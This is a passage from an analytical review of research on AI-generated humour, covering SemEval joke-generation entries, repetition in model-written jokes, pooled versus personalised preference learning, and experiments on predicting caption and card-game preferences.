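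The contest also couldn't show what a fixed prompt loses by ignoring the audience. Teams submitted their jokes in January and people voted in February, so no system could adapt a joke to the person judging it. The ratings also pool all the votes. Suppose jokes 1 and 3 from the table meet in such a contest, and voters who find both or neither amusing choose at random. If each voter's reactions to the two jokes are independent, joke 1 wins 65% of the votes in audience A and 25% in audience B, or 49% overall. The two jokes would get nearly equal ratings, even though joke 1 amuses 90% of audience A and 10% of audience B, while joke 3 amuses 60% of both.

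### The same prompt in three languages

RAGthoven, the entry by Šuppa and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct test of one prompt across cultures. It uses the same English instructions for all three languages and tells the model to write in the language of the headline. A planner finds two clashing ways to read the news and a harmless violation. It also sees four examples from a collection of 98 jokes drawn mainly from English sources, and is told to borrow their mechanisms but not their wording. A writer produces 12 jokes from the plan, and a critic diagnoses their faults and offers one or two revisions. A model judge then picks a winner for its surprise, harmlessness, concrete detail, strong ending and compliance with the contest's rules.

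RAGthoven shared first place with the baseline in all three languages. Its rating was 42 points above the baseline's in Spanish, 36 below in English and 8 below in Chinese. The system did best in Spanish, whereas we might expect it to do best in English if the English instructions and examples had badly distorted the jokes. All three gaps are within the margin of error, however, so the safest reading is that using English instructions for the other languages did no obvious harm.

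This doesn't mean that the jokes amused Spanish, Chinese and English speakers equally, because each language had its own entrants and voters, and a rating only compares a system with its rivals in that language. A system could have ranked first in Chinese even if voters disliked every joke. Šuppa and colleagues also suggest that the judge, using English-style criteria, may have discarded jokes that Spanish or Chinese readers would have preferred. They left a localised version for future work. A much better test of whether one prompt suits everyone would be to run the same model with and without instructions for Spanish humour and ask Spanish speakers which jokes they prefer.

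Other entries varied the style within one system. *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) describes a system that used 15 templates inspired by different comedians to produce up to 50 jokes for each input, written directly in each language. The system came second in Chinese. A wide range of styles makes it more likely that at least one joke suits a given audience, but somebody still has to choose that joke. Here a small trained model ranked the candidates and a person helped choose among them, so the judgement didn't come from the prompt alone.

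### Repetition

The contest required headlines and rare words because models repeat themselves so often. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in early 2023, requesting each in a new conversation. The same 25 jokes accounted for more than 90% of them. Four jokes, about an award-winning scarecrow, a blushing tomato, a sad maths book and untrustworthy atoms, made up half of the total. At those rates, someone who asked five times had roughly an even chance of getting the same joke twice.

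Jentzsch and Kersting rotated ten variations on "tell me a joke", and the wording made no noticeable difference, but none was designed to get something new. When they named a topic, ChatGPT did produce new jokes, often by putting new words into an old format, such as a machine learning algorithm that crosses the road. It could also damage a joke by combining it with another. In one answer, a man puts his money in a blender because he "wanted to make time fly". The original joke has a watch in the blender, and the money comes from a different joke about cold hard cash in a freezer.

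*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews research that traces much of models' repetition to the training stage in which they learn from people's preferences. One proposed cause is that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar ones, and training strengthens the tendency. In one study, a model kept its variety after training on examples but lost it after direct preference optimisation. On 40% to 79% of the questions in a standard test, the fully trained models gave answers that all meant the same thing. Training had narrowed the model's learned probabilities, so changing how it picks among likely words does not fully solve the problem.

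Later models still have the problem. In fiction, many of them return to the same few characters. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after one of these, a solitary lighthouse keeper, and according to the study of names, Google's Gemma models often write about a heroine called Elara. The old favourites also persist in jokes. The recent sample in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes chickens at séances and untrustworthy atoms. The paper also prints answers from a model trained by a method meant to preserve variety. These range from a duck in a bar to an alligator in a vest, but some are barely jokes, such as a warning not to leave clothes under trees because of the squirrels.

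Strong models that have to respond to a headline can't just recite the joke about atoms, but they may repeat themselves in less obvious ways. Šuppa and colleagues banned openings such as "Nothing says..." and "Turns out...", presumably because their models used them too often. They also found that asking for 12 candidates instead of four produced fewer jokes that restated the headline and more that used wordplay and double meanings. Tikhonov and Ivanov used a prompting trick to draw less probable candidates from a model. All of these instructions are universal, since none requires information about the listener.

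A universal prompt can therefore do a lot to reduce stale jokes by banning the best-known ones, requiring a link to something specific, and having the model discard its first few ideas. But it can't account for which jokes a particular listener has heard. A child may never have heard the scarecrow joke, while a regular user may be tired of one the model invented last week. To avoid repeating its own jokes to a user, the model needs a record of their past conversations, which is information about the audience.

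### The best case for a universal prompt

Even if a fixed prompt can't match each listener's taste, it might make every joke better. Some evidence comes from *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), which ran an automated tournament among nine language models, partly on inputs from the MWAHAHA contest. The winning jokes tended to use incongruity, brevity, escalation and absurdity well, and these mattered more than the size of the model. An instruction can ask for all four. Entrants who tried different prompts also reported gains. For example, *Exploring Prompt Strategies for Joke Generation Under Input Constraints* (Lawal and Aryal, 2026) found in preliminary tests that persona prompts beat generic ones.

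However, the tournament's judges were language models, which may score jokes that look well made higher than people would. The contest is a bigger problem for this argument, because its simple baseline prompts did as well with human voters as prompts full of comic theory. Instructions about craft probably help a weak model more than a strong one, which has already learned much of the craft in training.

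Better craft also leaves roughly the same gap between telling everyone one joke and matching jokes to audiences. If it added five points to every joke in the table, joke 3 would amuse 65% of listeners and matching would amuse 91%, still a difference of 26 points. Writing the instructions well is worthwhile because everyone would hear better jokes, but a universal prompt closes the gap only if it leads the model to jokes that both audiences like nearly as much as their favourites.

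The prompt can also close the gap by telling the model to ask who is listening. The instructions are then the same for everyone, but once the listener replies, the model is using π(*y* | *x*, *a*). This doesn't count as "one prompt" on the strong reading, but on the weak reading it is the best thing the prompt can do. Honest and informative answers would raise the figure in the example from 60% to as much as 86%.

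Some questions help the model more than others. Age and country are easy to ask about, but Rosenbusch and Visser found that such facts improved predictions of amusement only slightly. Before telling the joke about George Best's drinks, it would be more useful to ask whether the listener follows football, because the joke requires some knowledge of it. To learn about the listener's attitudes, the model could ask which subjects they would rather avoid or what made them laugh recently.

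Every question delays the joke, and someone who wanted a quick laugh may not want to answer questions first. The thresholds from the example can help the model decide whether to ask. If the request already makes one audience very likely, the model can skip the question and tell that audience's favourite. If it asks and the listener ignores the question, it can tell joke 3. It could also tell joke 3 first and then ask whether the listener would like the next one to be darker, sillier or about something else.

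## Learning one shared taste from many people's ratings

Asking listeners what they like only works if they can describe it, and picking the funnier of two jokes is much easier than explaining the choice. A developer can instead collect many people's choices between pairs of jokes, train one preference model on all of them, and have the system tell everyone the joke that the model ranks highest.

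### What a single score hides

Most pooled models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the gap between two jokes' scores to the chance that one beats the other. With only two jokes, the best-fitting scores are the ones that reproduce the share of comparisons that joke 1 won. If that share is P, the gap is:

*r*(1) − *r*(2) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 60% of people choose joke 1 with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. Overall, joke 1 wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons.

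| Who is judging | Chance of choosing joke 1 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (60%) | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Smaller group (40%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone together | 0.62 | +0.49 |

According to the pooled scores, joke 1 is slightly funnier. This matches neither group's opinion, since the larger group finds it much funnier and the smaller group finds it less funny. The pooled gap also differs from the average of the two groups' gaps, which would be 0.76.

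More votes of the same kind won't show whether the population is divided, because the totals would be the same if every person had a 62% chance of choosing joke 1. Asking the same people twice could reveal a division. If each person's two answers depend only on their taste and chance, about 76% of people in the divided population would pick the same joke both times, compared with 53% in the uniform one. But a pooled model doesn't use information about who gave which answer, so it couldn't detect this difference either.

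### Popular jokes and loved jokes

With more than two jokes, the pooled ranking can also go against the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of "hidden context", which is information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as which group they belong to. They proved that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

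Suppose 60% of people rank joke A first, B second and C last, while 40% rank B first, C second and A last. Everyone always chooses the joke they rank higher. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The pooled model therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If the builder removed C, A would come first.

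Choosing B might be good, because it is nobody's least favourite, while 40% of people like A least. But it is odd that the choice between A and B depends on whether the collection includes C. This method also gives people a reason to lie. If the larger group pretended to like C better than B, B's count would drop to 40% and their favourite, A, would win. This is probably a minor worry for jokes, since few people care enough about a joke website to vote tactically.

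A more serious problem is that a comparison shows which joke somebody prefers but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of the students who give feedback are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, even though poorer students badly need the information. In the same way, a model can learn to avoid a joke that a minority loves because most raters slightly prefer another.

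Ratings on a numerical scale can record how strongly people feel, and a model fitted to them by standard regression recovers the average rating. But someone who uses the whole scale then has more influence than someone who rates everything between 4 and 6.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average enjoyment can be lost when an AI learns from people's comparisons. In their model, each person has a number between 0 and 1 for how much they would enjoy each option. People choose between options by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these numbers multiplied by a constant, β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they would enjoy more. When β is 5, someone who would enjoy one joke completely and another not at all picks the first about 99% of the time.

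Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of listeners get an enjoyment of 1 from joke A and 0 from every other joke. The other listeners get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the other jokes. The average enjoyment is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for every other joke. But A's fans choose it 99% of the time and the other listeners choose it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other jokes also win half of theirs, so the results don't distinguish A from the rest even though its average enjoyment is two and a half times theirs.

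This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone with a mild preference of 0.1 picks the option they prefer 12 percentage points more often than chance. A preference ten times as strong raises this to 49 points, only about four times as much, so the people who care most have less influence than their enjoyment would justify.

A method's distortion is the best achievable average enjoyment divided by the average enjoyment it delivers, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

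(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40% of the possible enjoyment. For the usual method, which picks the option with the highest fitted score, the worst case is between 2.5 and 6.4. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of options that no other mixture would beat in a vote, achieves the lower limit. Engineers usually also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Under that restriction, the usual method's worst case grows exponentially with β, but the limit for Nash learning is the same as without the restriction.

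These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion for jokes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a more ordinary case with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured how well the result suited each of several groups. With Nash learning, which served everyone from the same mixture, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning its best coffee would have given it 28% more enjoyment. When the system knew which groups each person belonged to, this fell to 1.08. Tastes may be more divided in jokes than in coffee. But if Higashi is right that most people want the same qualities in jokes in different proportions, a pooled model should do much better than the worst case.

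A pooled model can also be designed to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The training data were chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish the two. The answers explained 53% of the variation in the predicted scores, compared with 89% and 77% when models were trained on each kind of rating separately. The drop showed that the raters were applying different standards. Another version, which scored answers by the low end of their predicted range, ranked a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of tests designed to provoke harm, compared with 25% for an ordinary pooled model.

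A joke system could use the same method to avoid jokes that many people would hate, much as the maximin rule does. But the spread doesn't show who would enjoy a divisive joke, so the system would have to withhold it even from the people who would love it.

### The New Yorker caption contest

Pooled votes have worked well in at least one case. Every week *The New Yorker*, an American magazine, publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Website visitors rate these as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, which produces a ranking. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 379 contests to test whether a language model could learn this crowd's taste. The model read a description of a cartoon and two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked between 1000 and 1009, and had to pick the higher-ranked one.

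They first corrected the machine-written descriptions, almost a quarter of which contained mistakes. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, the model they were testing, from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of why each caption was funny, written by the reasoning model o1-preview, raised it to 76%, whereas GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 of the contests. It then picked the crowd's favourite 82.4% of the time on the other 100 contests.

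Zhou and colleagues report an overall improvement from 67% to 82.4%. The starting figure is confusing because the untuned model is listed in its table as already having the explanations and the best persona prompt, a combination that scores about 76% elsewhere in the paper. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs may therefore have added anywhere from 6 to 15 points, and even 6 is a substantial gain from so few pairs.

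Persona prompts helped the same model much less. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine personas, including two New York lawyers in their fifties, a literature student, and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. On 200 pairs, the best persona, the female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%. Telling it to be Mankoff made no difference. With so few pairs, the best of nine prompts could easily gain three points by luck.

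The finding that personas add at most about three points applies only to GPT-4o. The best persona added 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for a Gemini model that had started at 47%, below chance, while every persona made o3-mini worse.

Personas probably did so little because each one described a single reader in a sentence or two, while the task was to predict the average of many people's votes. Knowing that someone is a lawyer who grew up reading the magazine hardly helps to decide between two captions. The prompts also included five examples of the crowd's choices, but the model needed thousands.

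To compare the model with people, Zhou and colleagues asked five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, to judge pairs from 50 of the contests. They also tested everyone on harder pairs, in which both captions were fairly good.

| Judge | Top ten against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompts only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
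| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The tuned model did better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one, Mankoff. These results don't fit the claim in one of the paper's table captions that the model beat the best expert, or the figure of 90% given elsewhere in the paper for expert accuracy. The experts judged few pairs, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

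The comparison also favours the model because the scoring measured agreement with the crowd, whose choices the model had trained on. The instructions asked the experts which caption was the funniest, so an expert with excellent but unusual taste would have scored badly.

Even experts who know the contest well often disagree with each other. Two of the five, chosen at random, picked the same caption in 68% of the harder pairs and only 77% of the easier ones, even though the captions in each easier pair were about a thousand places apart in the crowd's ranking.

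This is why a model can predict a crowd's preferences well without predicting what any one reader will enjoy. In the earlier example, where joke 1 won 62% of comparisons, a model that always picks joke 1 is right about the crowd's preference every time. But it correctly predicts a randomly chosen person's choice 62% of the time, and the choice of someone in the smaller group only 20% of the time. A model could reach 82.4% accuracy on the crowd's ranking whether the crowd mostly agrees or is badly split.

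The magazine's editors may also prefer different captions than its crowd does. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested an expert from their own team. On pairs built from finalists' captions, which editors choose, the expert got every answer right. On pairs taken from the crowd's ranking, the expert agreed with the crowd 60% of the time on the easier pairs and 40% on the harder ones. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while crowds prefer captions that more people can appreciate. That is plausible, but they tested only one expert, and Zhou and colleagues' experts agreed with the crowd much more often on similar pairs.

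*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) handles the difference between the editors' picks and the crowd's ratings by recording them separately, and it forbids treating the crowd's ratings as the truth. Builders of joke-writing systems could do the same, then train on the editors' picks if they accept Hume's account of good judges, or on the crowd's ratings if they want to amuse the magazine's readers.

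### Choosing among fifty jokes

The caption models ranked jokes that people had written. Tikhonov and Ivanov used pooled votes to choose among the 50 candidates that their MWAHAHA system, lmfaoooo, wrote for each task. They argue that language models can now easily write plausible jokes and that the hard part is choosing the one an audience will like best.

To find the 17 features on which the system compares jokes, the researchers showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked for seven to ten short descriptions of how each pair differed. They grouped several thousand of these descriptions, dropped the small groups and merged duplicates. The remaining features include economy of words, avoiding cliché, references that most people understand, and dark humour.

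In one example comparison, the first joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order, and the second is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. The second joke won on wordplay and economy, and the first on subverting expectations.

The statistical model that combines these comparisons learns from people's choices how much weight to give each feature, and it uses the same weights for every listener. If most voters dislike dark humour, the model will give dark jokes lower scores even for someone who loves them. The same features could describe many different tastes if the weights varied between listeners.

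Tikhonov and Ivanov tested the method on three collections of comparisons. One came from votes on Reddit, one from paid raters recruited through the company Scale AI, and one from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare jokes by language models. The table shows how often a model trained on one collection correctly predicted the choices in another, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
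|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit predicted Reddit users' preferences well but did barely better than guessing on the other collections. The one trained on paid raters' judgments did better on both of the other collections than on its own. Accuracy averaged about 75% when models were tested on the collection they were trained on and just over 60% when they were tested on a different one, so part of what they learned was shared across collections. For example, clear punch lines and subverted expectations helped to predict choices in all three.

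Differences in the jokes, rather than in people's taste, could explain the drop between collections. Humor Arena's jokes are one-liners written by language models, while Reddit's come from its users. A joke's votes on Reddit also depend on when it was posted and how many people saw it. To isolate taste, researchers would need different audiences to judge the same pairs of jokes.

Tikhonov and Ivanov also tried asking a language model which joke was better, without giving it any features. It agreed with people on only 41% of the Reddit pairs, 32% of the paid raters' pairs and 37% of those from Humor Arena. They don't explain why it did worse than chance. If it preferred the jokes that people disliked, then reversing its answers would score 68% on the paid raters' pairs, better than the 64% from the feature method. It may instead have often failed to choose and been marked wrong each time.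 Or its answers may have been matched to the wrong jokes. Until someone finds the cause, 50% is a safer baseline for judging how much the features helped.

Tikhonov and Ivanov couldn't use the contest's trial votes to adjust their preference model, so they used Humor Arena's voters as a stand-in for English, Spanish and Chinese speakers. Their system came second in Spanish and first in Chinese. We might expect it to have done badly in those languages if the voters' taste had been very different from that of Spanish or Chinese speakers, so the results are some evidence that a shared procedure can work across languages when it writes new jokes in each one.

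lmfaoooo's result is weaker evidence for a shared taste. The organisers' baseline did at least as well without a preference model, so the result may be mostly due to the commercial models that wrote lmfaoooo's candidates, which already contain a great deal of knowledge about humour in Spanish and Chinese. A good test would have Spanish speakers compare the preference model's choice with a joke picked at random from the same 50 candidates. If they didn't prefer the model's choice, the taste learned from Humor Arena hadn't helped.

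### Moving from one kind of humour to another

Nobody can collect votes on every kind of joke, so a pooled model will have to judge some kinds it has never seen. Turgeman and colleagues tested this on the easier task of telling jokes from non-jokes, using satirical headlines, joking questions about Amazon products, one-liners and dad jokes. The best score on an unfamiliar kind of humour was 75%, from a model trained on the Amazon questions and tested on headlines. Dad jokes were the hardest unfamiliar kind, with models trained on one of the other kinds scoring between 51% and 65%.

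With the total number of examples held constant, training on two kinds of humour instead of one raised average accuracy on kinds not used in training by two or three points. Adding a third kind made little further difference. With three kinds, each supplied only a third of the examples, but accuracy on the kinds used in training fell by less than two points on average. If preferences work the same way, a builder with a limited budget should collect votes on several kinds of joke, even if that means fewer votes on each.

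These experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023 that Turgeman and colleagues chose partly because they did little better than guessing before training. Current models would probably score much higher. A model may also have been able to pass some of the tests without understanding humour. The serious headlines came from real news outlets and the funny ones from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, so a model could have learned to recognise *The Onion*'s style.

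A perfect score at detecting jokes wouldn't show that a model can predict which ones people like. In Castro and colleagues' study of Spanish tweets, people agreed fairly well about which tweets were jokes but hardly at all about how funny they were. A perfect detector would classify both the old joke about the award-winning scarecrow and the line about George Best's drinks as jokes, but it wouldn't help a comedian in São Paulo choose between them.

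## Tuning jokes to a group or a person

To choose between those two jokes, the comedian needs to know something about the people in the room, and a system can use such information too. The audience may be as broad as half the world or as narrow as one person. Examples are easier to collect for a broad group, but the group's typical taste may differ greatly from a given member's.

### Captions for "Eastern" and "Western" readers

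Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, trained a model to write a funny caption when given a picture and a culture, either "Eastern" or "Western". They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, and trained it in three stages.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 pictures with Western captions, mainly to teach it the task. The model then wrote eight captions for each picture, and a model judge ranked them along with a reference caption. Captions that beat the reference received a positive reward and the others a negative one, and training made the better captions in each batch more probable. A model trained this way may learn tricks that score well with the judge without being funny, so the researchers also penalised captions that resembled examples of known faults.

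The third stage used 1,000 examples. Half were new pictures with Eastern captions. Another 30% were Eastern captions for pictures already in the training collection, so that the model could learn to make a different joke about the same scene. The remaining 20% were Western captions, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

The test used 1,000 other pictures and scored captions out of ten on six qualities. The table shows two of them, humour and "contextual fit", which is how naturally a caption draws on the stated culture.

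| Model | Fit, Western | Humour, Western | Fit, Eastern | Humour, Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 5.49 | 6.41 | 5.22 | 6.63 |
| After the two Western stages | 6.62 | 6.65 | 5.43 | 5.97 |
| After all three stages | 6.63 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 6.11 | 6.76 | 5.72 | 6.74 |

Training raised contextual fit by more than a point for both cultures but hardly changed humour. Tuning for one audience can also make a model worse for another. In the second row, training on Western captions made the Eastern ones less funny. The third stage did little more than reverse this loss, although doing so took only 800 Eastern captions.

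Naming the culture in the prompt may matter more than the training. The untrained model scored 3.97 for fit when the prompt named no culture, and naming one raised the score by 1.5 points for Western captions and 1.25 for Eastern ones. But it is unclear what "fit" means for a caption that wasn't written for any culture.

People scored only a fifth of the test captions, and a model judge scored the rest. Since a model judge also ranked the captions during training, some of the improvement in fit may come from learning to write captions that such judges score highly. Xu and colleagues checked three possible judges against human verdicts on pairs of captions. All three were less reliable when the captions were close in quality, so small differences in the humour scores are hard to trust.

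The labels "Eastern" and "Western" are also very coarse. A reader in Dhaka might find a caption about Chinese office life as foreign as one about Thanksgiving. The "Eastern" captions were in Chinese and the "Western" ones in English, and Xu and colleagues accept that their design can't fully separate culture from language.

### Predicting which jokes a person will like

Jester, the website whose ratings Higashi reanalysed, was recommending jokes to individuals more than twenty years ago. *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) describes its method, a form of collaborative filtering. The method predicts what someone will like from other people's ratings, without needing the text of the jokes.

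Everyone first rates the same few jokes, so this part of the ratings table has no gaps. The program then applies principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings on which people differ most. Suppose these jokes are two puns and two dark jokes, and people who like one pun tend to like the other and dislike the dark jokes. The program can then replace the four ratings with a single number, such as the average for the puns minus the average for the dark jokes. If Ann rates the puns 8 and 6 and the dark jokes −4 and −2, her number is 7 − (−3) = 10.

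Eigentaste sorts people with similar numbers into clusters in advance. After a new visitor rates the common jokes, it finds their cluster and recommends other jokes that the cluster liked. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2000) emphasise the method's speed. Standard methods take longer as the number of users grows, but Eigentaste takes about the same time.

Eigentaste still tunes jokes to a group, but it groups people by their taste in jokes instead of their nationality. It works only if visitors disagree about the common jokes, since a joke that everyone likes doesn't help identify which group a visitor belongs to.

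A simple version of the method could also put people who give high ratings in the same cluster even if they like different jokes. Lemire (2005) adjusted Eigentaste so that it no longer mattered whether someone rated everything higher or used a wider range of numbers. On Jester's data, this version outperformed Eigentaste 2.0 by 20%. Some of that gain may come from predicting how generously people rate, so they wouldn't necessarily enjoy its recommendations 20% more.

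Higashi's figures allow a rough estimate of how much personal ratings improve the choice of joke. A joke's popularity correlated at 0.34 with an individual's ratings, and adding 100 of that person's own ratings raised the correlation to about 0.47. If a system picks, from ten jokes, the one it predicts a person will rate highest, and ratings follow a bell curve, the chosen joke's rating should exceed the person's average by about 1.54 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations (the usual distance of their ratings from that average). This gives 0.52 standard deviations using popularity alone and 0.72 after adding the 100 personal ratings, an improvement of nearly 40%.

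Collaborative filtering can't predict a person's reaction to a joke that a language model has just written, because nobody has rated it yet. *Federated Learning for Personalized Humor Recognition* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes FedHumor, a system that predicts the reaction from the joke's text. A central computer sends a language model to each user's device, which trains it on that user's ratings and sends back only the changes. The central computer averages all users' changes and sends out the improved model. Each device also adjusts the model's predictions to how often its user finds things funny.

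FedHumor did slightly better than the same language model with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 66.5 against 64.9 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed jokes and false alarms. However, its users were simulated. Guo and colleagues took news headlines that people had edited to make them funny, averaged five people's ratings of each, and gave each simulated user a cut-off. Users liked every headline whose average rating met their cut-off, so a user with a cut-off of 1.8 was harder to please than one with a cut-off of 1.0.

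All of these users would rank the headlines in the same order, so they have the same taste and differ only in how generously they rate. One headline, "Royal wedding: Meghan's elbow in detail", got ratings of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 3, but the experiment replaced these with their average, 2. FedHumor shows that devices can train a shared model without sending anyone's ratings to a central computer, but not that such a model can learn individual tastes, such as Ann's liking for puns and Ben's for dark jokes.

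### Training a model to write for one person

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, developed a method called P-RLHF that adapts what a model writes. It represents each user by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the language model reads before the user's request. In one version, the embedding for user *i* is:

*e*(*i*) = *e*(0) + *o*(*i*)

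Here *e*(0) represents what users have in common and *o*(*i*) represents how user *i* differs. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean. Training adjusts them together with the language model, using a personalised form of direct preference optimisation. This makes the answers each user preferred more probable for that user. Part of the training ignores who made each choice, which teaches the model what to do for a new user, who gets *e*(0) alone. Another version builds every user's embedding from a small number of shared ones, so that the model can learn about one user's tastes from the choices of similar users. Users can also describe their preferences in words, which the model takes as input.

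The method can learn opposite preferences. In one test, Li and colleagues took ten people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries and changed them so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The model learned to write long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three.

Li and colleagues regard the empty summaries as ideal, because a user who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. This reasoning could mislead a joke-writer. Someone who always picks the shorter of two jokes still wants a joke, and someone who always picks the darker one may not want the darkest joke a model can write.

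Another test used conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. GPT-4o, role-playing each user, compared the personalised answers with those of a model given the users' self-descriptions but no embeddings. The three personalised versions won between 62% and 66% of 76 comparisons. But Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. None of the tests involved jokes, and GPT-4o may not have shared the real users' tastes.

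### One model guesses what another finds funny

A model may be able to learn a person's taste from examples in its prompt, without extra training. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) tested this with the family edition of a party game in which players complete a sentence with the card they expect a judge to find funniest. GPT-4o was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 guessed which of two cards GPT-4o preferred.

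Winter and Lakhany first had both models choose between every pair of 32 answer cards for each of 11 sentences. They presented each pair in both orders, because models may favour an answer for its position. They then kept only the hands on which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards, repeating the comparisons until no more hands dropped out. They used 97 of the remaining 244 hands as examples and the other 147 as the test.

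| What Claude knew | Correct guesses out of 147 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a judge; it chose the card it found funnier | 1 | 0.7% |
| That it should choose what the judge would prefer | 28 | 19.0% |
| That the judge was GPT-4o | 38 | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices on the 97 example hands | 107 | 72.8% |
| Those choices and GPT-4o's reasons for them | 121 | 82.3% |

Examples helped far more than the judge's name, which fits the finding that persona prompts did little to predict the *New Yorker* crowd's choices. But Claude could have scored very well without learning anything about GPT-4o's sense of humour. The two models disagreed on every hand, so a player that always reversed its own choice would have got 146 of the 147 right, or 99.3%, well above Claude's best result.

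Claude could have noticed this pattern from the examples, all of which showed GPT-4o picking the card Claude liked less. The reasons may have helped by explaining GPT-4o's taste, or just by making the pattern more obvious. With 97 examples and only 32 answer cards, each card appeared about six times on average, so Claude could also have learned which cards GPT-4o usually picked without working out why.

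A better test would include hands on which the models agree. If half the hands were of this kind, Claude would score only about 50% whether it followed its own taste or reversed it. Winter and Lakhany suggest testing several judges on the same cards, which would show whether a player's guesses change with the judge. New answer cards would prevent Claude from relying on card counts.

Neither party in the experiment was human, and people would probably be harder to predict. The experiment kept only the hands on which GPT-4o's choices were stable, whereas when people in Rosenbusch and Visser's study rated the same jokes a few days apart, their ratings correlated at just 0.49. GPT-4o could also give a reason for all 97 choices. Few people would have the patience to do that, and people can't always explain why they laughed. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a model can use past choices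 to set aside its own taste, and a builder could test this on people quite cheaply.

### Objections to tuning

People often object that tuning jokes to a group relies on stereotypes. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on why people label the same text differently, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that group identity doesn't consistently predict individual judgements. They cite one study in which adding people's demographic details to a model gave limited gains, and another in which moral values affected judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

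A builder can reply that a group label is only a first guess, which the person's own choices should quickly replace. Suppose 60% of people in a country prefer puns to dark jokes, the rest prefer dark jokes, and each choice someone makes matches their real preference 85% of the time. When a person picks a dark joke over a pun, the probability that they prefer puns falls from 60% to 21%. Two choices by the same person would contradict each other about 25% of the time, roughly the inconsistency rate Xu and Jurgens report for four other language tasks. This works only if the system keeps offering both kinds of joke, because someone who is offered only puns can't show that they prefer dark jokes.

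New users are a related problem because they haven't made any choices yet. P-RLHF gives them the shared embedding and Eigentaste has them rate a common set of jokes, so both begin with what other people like. If a system predicts a new user's group with less than the break-even accuracy calculated earlier, it could also start with a joke that most audiences enjoy.

Tuning may also work worst for the people who need it most, those who often disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 English datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and emotion. They measured how often each person's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same text. For each standard deviation by which someone disagreed more than average, the squared error of the predictions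 rose by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an increase of one standard deviation, a typical error of 20 points on a 100-point scale would rise to about 25.

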